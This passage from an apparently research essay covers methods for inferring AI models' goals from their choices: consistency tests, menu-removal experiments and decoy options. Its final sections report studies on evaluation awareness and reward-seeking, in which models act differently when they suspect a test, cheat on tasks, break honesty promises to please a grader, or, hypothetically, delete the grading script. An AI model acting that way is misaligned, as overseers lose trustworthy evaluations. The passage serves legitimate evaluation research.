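For example, a model that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance would have a penalty of 0.05. The guarantee for purchases needs a condition, because the efficiency index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that this case has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget.

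Andrews has not trained a model this way. In a 2023 study that he discusses, GPT-3.5 already averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index, though the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Valkanova and Yordanov's decoys influenced GPT-3.5's hiring choices, so a high score on budgets doesn't imply stable choices from listed options. For listed options, Chang and colleagues' distance from random utility could serve as a penalty.

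### Training on consistent examples

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object that a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways and that the efficiency index is sensitive to how the test is designed. They build consistency into the training data instead. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each choosing among three goods at 50 sets of prices. The program drew bundles at random and kept only those that left the shopper's history consistent with GARP.

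They used these histories to train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts numerical series and is not a language model. The trained model then predicted choices by 154 people in an earlier investment experiment, given each person's first 35 choices. Training reduced the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five to fifteen. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on consistent examples helped predict the choices of a group in which most people were inconsistent. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

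It isn't clear that consistency produced the gain. Every simulated shopper also spent the whole budget, so the most they could afford of a good fell when its price rose. Chronos-2 may have improved by learning this arithmetic. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original one and with random affordable bundles. A better comparison would be with a model trained on simulated shoppers who spend their whole budget but violate GARP. The experiment also measures how well a model predicts other people's choices, not how consistent its own choices are.

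### Consistency, goals and evidence

Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy all these conditions while pursuing a terrible objective. It could also satisfy them with a trivial one. A model that always split its budget equally among the goods, whatever they were, would satisfy GARP, because some utility function makes equal spending optimal.

Buchanan and Foster trained one model to be almost indifferent to risk and another to avoid it, and you could not have told which was which from their consistency scores alone.

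Mazeika and colleagues also replaced a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to choose between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But it gave its highest-utility answer to open questions less often, 30.0% of the time compared with 36.6% before, so training on pairs didn't strengthen the link between its measured preferences and its other answers.

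Training for consistency also makes passing the test weaker evidence of stable goals. Suppose that 90% of models with stable goals pass a test and only 10% of other models do. If we initially thought a model was equally likely to be either kind, a pass would raise the probability that it has stable goals to 90%. If training on the test let 80% of the other models pass too, a pass would raise that probability only to 53%.

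This problem could affect the ladders, because *Incoherent Values?* suggests using them as a training signal in future work. If the reward were only the share of curves that never fall, a model could get the full reward by always answering A.

Testing a trained model on a kind of choice it wasn't trained on would restore some of the lost evidence. Buchanan and Foster's models, for example, were trained only on choices where the added portfolio was inferior. Testing them with an added clone or compromise option would show whether they had learned to ignore other options in general.

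## Using menu removal to identify a model's goals

Models with very different goals can be equally consistent, and models that fail the same test may do so for unrelated reasons. For example, one may minimise regret while another favours whichever option is listed second. To distinguish such models, an experimenter has to look at which removals change the choice and which option the model switches to.

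### Running the experiment

A full menu-removal experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the wording of four or five options, and write down what each candidate goal predicts.
2. Offer every menu of two or more options, each in a fresh conversation.
3. Shuffle the order of the options and their labels.
4. Repeat each query many times, including identical repeats to measure noise.
5. Compare each menu with the menus that have one option fewer.
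6. Use the best-fitting goal to predict choices from menus kept out of the analysis.

Researchers have tried most of these steps on AI models, but not all of them together. Chang and colleagues shuffled their watches and repeated each menu 2,000 times, but offered only 3% of the menus with more than three watches. Rajput and colleagues came closest to the whole procedure in their $6.79 experiment on Jev, although they added options to a fixed pair instead of offering every menu. They sent their calls in random order so any change in the service during the run would affect all menus alike, and repeated the two-option questions at the end to check for drift.

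The test needed few queries partly because Jev returns probabilities. If a model returns only answers, an experimenter needs about 390 replies per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the model chooses an option, at the usual 5% significance level. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, so testing them all takes about 4,300 replies.

With four options, there are 16 ways to remove one option and leave at least two, which gives 36 before-and-after comparisons for the options that remain. Even if no removal had any effect, about two of the 36 would look significant at the 5% level, so the analysis has to correct for the number of tests, as Rajput and colleagues did.

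The options should also be fairly close in value. When the right label and its main rival each had at least 5% of the probability, adding a label that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top answer in 14–16% of cases, compared with 5–6% for all the bank messages.

### Passing by luck

A model's answers could fit a ranking by chance. The table gives the probability of this for a model that picks uniformly at random, once from each menu.

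| Options | Menus | Possible choice functions | Rankings | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 26 | About 310 billion | 120 | About 1 in 2.6 billion |

For four options, the count is $2^6 \times 3^4 \times 4 = 20{,}736$, because there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of four.

Three options are too few for a convincing test, especially if the experimenter wants to allow for an occasional mistake. With three options, every choice function either comes from a ranking or would after changing one answer. With four options, this is true of only 384 of the 20,736 possible choice functions, or 1.9%.

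Forgiving one mistake is reasonable when the model answers each menu only once. Suppose a model has a ranking of four options but gives a random wrong answer on 5% of menus. It passes the strict test only about 60% of the time, but about 92% of the time if the experimenter allows one changed answer.

A model can also pass reliably by following a rule that ignores what the options offer. Shuffling the options exposes a model that always picks the first one, but not a model that always picks the one with the longest description, because that rule ranks the options consistently, whatever their order. To detect it, the experimenter has to rewrite the descriptions so that different options have the longest one.

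### What each removal tests

| Option removed | What the removal tests | Tried on AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| One the model didn't choose | Whether it keeps its original choice, as alpha requires | Yes, with films and office tasks |
| A decoy | Whether the target was popular because it looked better than the decoy | Yes, with job candidates |
| A clone | Which options gain the clone's share | Yes, with labels for messages |
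| The best option | Which option takes its place | Partly, by deleting correct exam answers |
| One that affects whether a norm applies | Whether the model follows that norm | Still a proposal |

If the model's answers vary, the condition to test is regularity rather than alpha. A decoy effect violates regularity and is also evidence against some explanations of the model's choices. For example, a regret minimiser ignores dominated options, so if removing one changes the model's choice, simple regret can't explain the change.

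Removing a clone is useful because different models of choice predict different results. When the paraphrase of the wrong label was removed from Jev's menu, 87% of the paraphrase's share went to the original wrong label. Luce's model predicts that only 27% would go there and the rest would go to the right label.

A paraphrase is rarely a perfect clone, though. Rajput and colleagues found that the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording in 25% of cases. An experimenter should first offer a menu of just the two versions, and use the pair only if the model picks each about equally often.

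Alpha doesn't restrict what a model chooses once its favourite option is removed, but the new choices can show which options the model treats as similar. Suppose a model picks pie 60% of the time, brownies 30% and mousse 10%. Under Luce's model, removing the pie should raise brownies to 75% and mousse to 25%. If brownies rise to 88%, the model may be deciding on a baked dessert first and then choosing which one. A model may also refuse to choose once its favourite is gone, as GPT-4o-mini did when PrefGraph offered it only mild responses to serious moderation cases. The experimenter should record a refusal as a separate answer, not as a mistake.

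Testing whether a norm explains a choice requires an extra control. Suppose an assistant can book meeting rooms for its user's optional rehearsal. When two similar rooms are free, it books one. When only one is free, it books nothing, perhaps to leave the last room for someone who needs it more. The experimenter can run both menus again after telling the assistant that nobody else needs a room that day. If it now books the last room, consideration for others is a good explanation. If it still books nothing, that explanation looks wrong, and the experimenter shouldn't just invent another norm to fit the result.

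### Showing an option without offering it

Deleting an option removes both the model's chance to choose it and whatever the model could have learned from seeing it, while keeping the option visible but unavailable (a "phantom option") removes only the chance to choose it.

Let $L$ be the log-odds of choosing x over y. The total effect of a third option z has two parts:

$$L_{\text{available}} - L_{\text{deleted}} = \big(L_{\text{available}} - L_{\text{phantom}}\big) + \big(L_{\text{phantom}} - L_{\text{deleted}}\big).$$

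The first difference on the right is the effect of being able to choose z, and the second is the effect of seeing z listed as unavailable.

The diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen should still order steak if the frog's legs are listed but sold out. A regret minimiser that considers only the payoffs it could have had should treat such a phantom option like a deleted one. The newspaper reader responds differently from both, because banned papers displayed at a newsstand are phantoms, and the reader is protesting against the ban.

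Valkanova and Yordanov tested only the second difference, using job candidates who had no work permit. Candidates better than both of the original two never had a permit, while all the others did. No added candidate appeared both with and without a permit, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of availability.

The reason the option is missing also matters. A product marked "sold out" may seem popular, which could make similar products more attractive. A statement that the experimenter withdrew one option at random would provide less information about the options.

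The forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example of how much an added option can reveal. Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The writer puts B's chance of winning at just under 25%, which makes it worth less than £7.50, and so prefers A. Bet C is then added, paying £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. This offer strongly suggests that the smallest factor is 71, which ends in 1, so the writer now prefers B.

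A commenter suggests showing all the options before offering smaller menus. In a test of a language model, every prompt could begin with the same catalogue and end with the options available. The model would then have the same information for each menu, and any remaining menu effect would need another explanation. A model that can factor 1,019,489 by itself should choose B with or without the catalogue.

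The catalogue could hide a real decoy effect, because the model may still use options it can't choose as points of comparison. Running the experiment both with and without the catalogue would reveal whether this happens.

### From patterns to goals

The table matches patterns of choice with possible explanations. Each explanation has a rival that could produce much the same pattern, so the last column gives a possible way to tell the two apart.

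| Candidate | Pattern to look for | Check against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | The model picks the same favourite whenever it is available | Reword the options, in case the model is following their length or style |
| Mixture of rankings | Answers vary, but removing options never makes another less likely | Check the Block–Marschak inequalities as well as regularity |
| Incomplete preferences | The model picks x+ over x, but neither reliably beats y | Make larger improvements, in case the model is just bad at telling y from the others |
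| Regret | Only options that raise the best payoff in some state change the choice | Change the size of that payoff |
| Norm | The choice changes when an option becomes, say, the last or largest | State that the reason for the norm doesn't apply |
| Inference from the menu | A phantom has nearly the same effect as an available option | Give the same information elsewhere in the prompt |
| Surface heuristic | The choice follows position, labels or wording | Replace the removed option with irrelevant text of equal length |

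Listing an option as unavailable (a phantom) can't distinguish inference from a surface heuristic, because the option's text stays in the prompt. Replacing the option with irrelevant text is a better control, since it keeps the prompt the same length without adding information about the options.

A model may also combine several of these. Jev's odds moved slightly when Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated label, and much more when they added a paraphrase. A surface effect could explain the small shift but probably not all of the larger one.

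### Regret or the middle option?

Suppose a model picks b from three options with these payoffs in two states of the world, whose probabilities it doesn't know:

- a pays 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, written (10, 0)
- b pays (4, 4)
- c pays (0, 12)

Minimax regret explains this choice, as calculated earlier, but a simple preference for compromises explains it equally well because b is the middle option in both states.

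Replacing c with c′, which pays (0, 5), distinguishes the two explanations. The best available payoffs are now 10 and 5. Option a falls short of them by at most 5, b by at most 6, and c′ by at most 10. A regret minimiser therefore picks a, while a model that takes the middle option still picks b.

If the model picks b again, regret looks unlikely. The model might prefer compromises, but it might instead maximise its worst payoff. Or it might treat the two states as equally likely and be averse to risk, for example by maximising the average square root of the payoffs. Two more menus, using a new option d that pays (7, 2), separate these rules.

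| Rule | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c′} | {a, b, d} | {b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | b | a | d | c |
| Take the middle option | b | b | d | b |
| Maximise the worst payoff | b | b | b | b |
| Maximise the average payoff | c | a | a | c |
| Maximise the average square root | b | b | d | d |

Each rule gives a different row. Only the fourth menu separates the middle rule from the square-root rule, which is an ordinary ranking with d first and b second. On the first three menus, a model that always takes the middle option looks coherent.

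The table shows regret calculated from the payoffs as written. A regret minimiser that used their square roots instead would choose b, b, d and b, the same as the middle rule. Raising a's payoff in state 1 from 10 to 25 makes their choices differ again. From (25, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 5), this regret minimiser chooses a, because a's largest regret is about 2.2, compared with 3 for b. The middle rule still chooses b. The middle rule depends only on the order of the payoffs, so an experimenter can identify it by changing the sizes of the payoffs while keeping their order the same.

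Randomising would produce another pattern. The coin-tossing regret minimiser described earlier, which never takes b from {a, b, c}, would take it half the time from {a, b, c′}. These menus are a proposal, and a real test would need several versions of each, with different payoffs and subjects, to check that the result didn't depend on one set of numbers.

### When several goals fit

The table includes only the five rules that someone thought of. With enough freedom to invent rules, an observer can always find several that fit the choices seen so far. For example, the universal logit model can fit any positive choice probabilities.

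A fairer test is to predict choices from new menus. An experimenter could use {a, b, c} and {a, b, c′} to narrow down the candidates, then see which of them predicts the choices from the other two menus. Khan and colleagues found that Laya's choices between pairs poorly predicted its choices from long lists, which shows why this test is needed. The new menus should include different kinds of option, such as a clone if the earlier menus contained only decoys.

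Even a good prediction of a model's choices may not separate its goals from its beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. One path takes a single step left, to the edge of the grid, and another takes two steps. The person prefers the shorter path because they believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. If this belief is false, an observer who assumes the person knows that will wrongly conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

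Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring each path by the reward so far plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fitting this model to the person's choices recovers what the person wants even if their beliefs about the grid are wrong. A menu experiment could apply this idea by separately estimating how good the model thinks each option is and how much it expects to gain from it. A simpler precaution is to use options whose results the prompt states in full, which makes false beliefs less likely.

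### When the menu looks like a test

A language model may also form a belief about the experiment itself. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a report on its safety tests. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

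Those were audits of the model's behaviour, so a question about cameras or desserts might arouse much less suspicion. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes what the model does.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

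An option could have the same effect as that line. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug properly, hard-code the expected answer, or delete the script that grades its work. The option to delete the script looks like bait, so the agent suspects a test and fixes the bug. When the experimenter removes that option, the agent hard-codes the answer. These choices violate alpha, but the bait changed only the agent's estimate of whether someone is watching. An observer might wrongly attribute the violation to a preference for compromise or to a norm about what to do when serious cheating is possible.

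One possible control is to announce a test in half the prompts for each menu. If suspicion causes the menu effect, the effect should be smaller among the prompts that announce a test, because the agent then learns nothing new from the bait. Convincing a model that it is not being tested is harder. Researchers could instead look for menus that change naturally in ordinary use, for example when a shop runs out of a product.

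### Changing beliefs instead of menus

Another approach is to change what the model believes and leave the prompt alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether models try to satisfy the people they are supposed to serve or the grader, the automated process that scores their work during training. When the same behaviour would satisfy both, researchers can't tell from it which one the model is trying to satisfy.

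They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and $R_2$ how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes. The measure is

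$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They also applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The task made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 4.2 nats. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of about 0.7 nats.

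Højmark and colleagues train the beliefs into the model partly because models can recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users would prefer. But their method requires permission to train the model, whereas anyone who can send prompts can run a menu-removal experiment. The invented documents can also have side effects. Both sets made the earlier version of o3 keep its promise more often, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

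Researchers could usefully check menu tests the way Højmark and colleagues checked their method. They trained three models, each to please a known target (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and then tried to identify each model's target. Their first version failed because it described only one party's preferences at a time. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law favours a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. Setting two parties' preferences against each other solved this problem, and the revised method correctly identified each model's target on short programming tasks.

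Buchanan and Foster trained models to have known attitudes to risk and recovered those attitudes from the models' choices. The next step would be to train one model to minimise regret, another to take the middle option and a third to follow a norm, then have researchers who don't know which is which try to identify them using menu removal. If the method couldn't identify deliberately trained goals, there would be little reason to trust it on other models. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because goals that arise in ordinary training may be weaker or more mixed.

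Researchers could also combine the two methods. Suppose a model favours a camera when a shop also lists an overpriced version of it. They could train one copy of the model on documents claiming that shops do this only with excellent cameras, and another on documents claiming that shops do it only with cameras they can't sell. If the model is drawing conclusions from the menu, the overpriced version should make the camera more attractive to the first copy and less attractive to the second. If it makes the camera equally attractive to both, the model is probably responding to the comparison itself or to the layout of the list.
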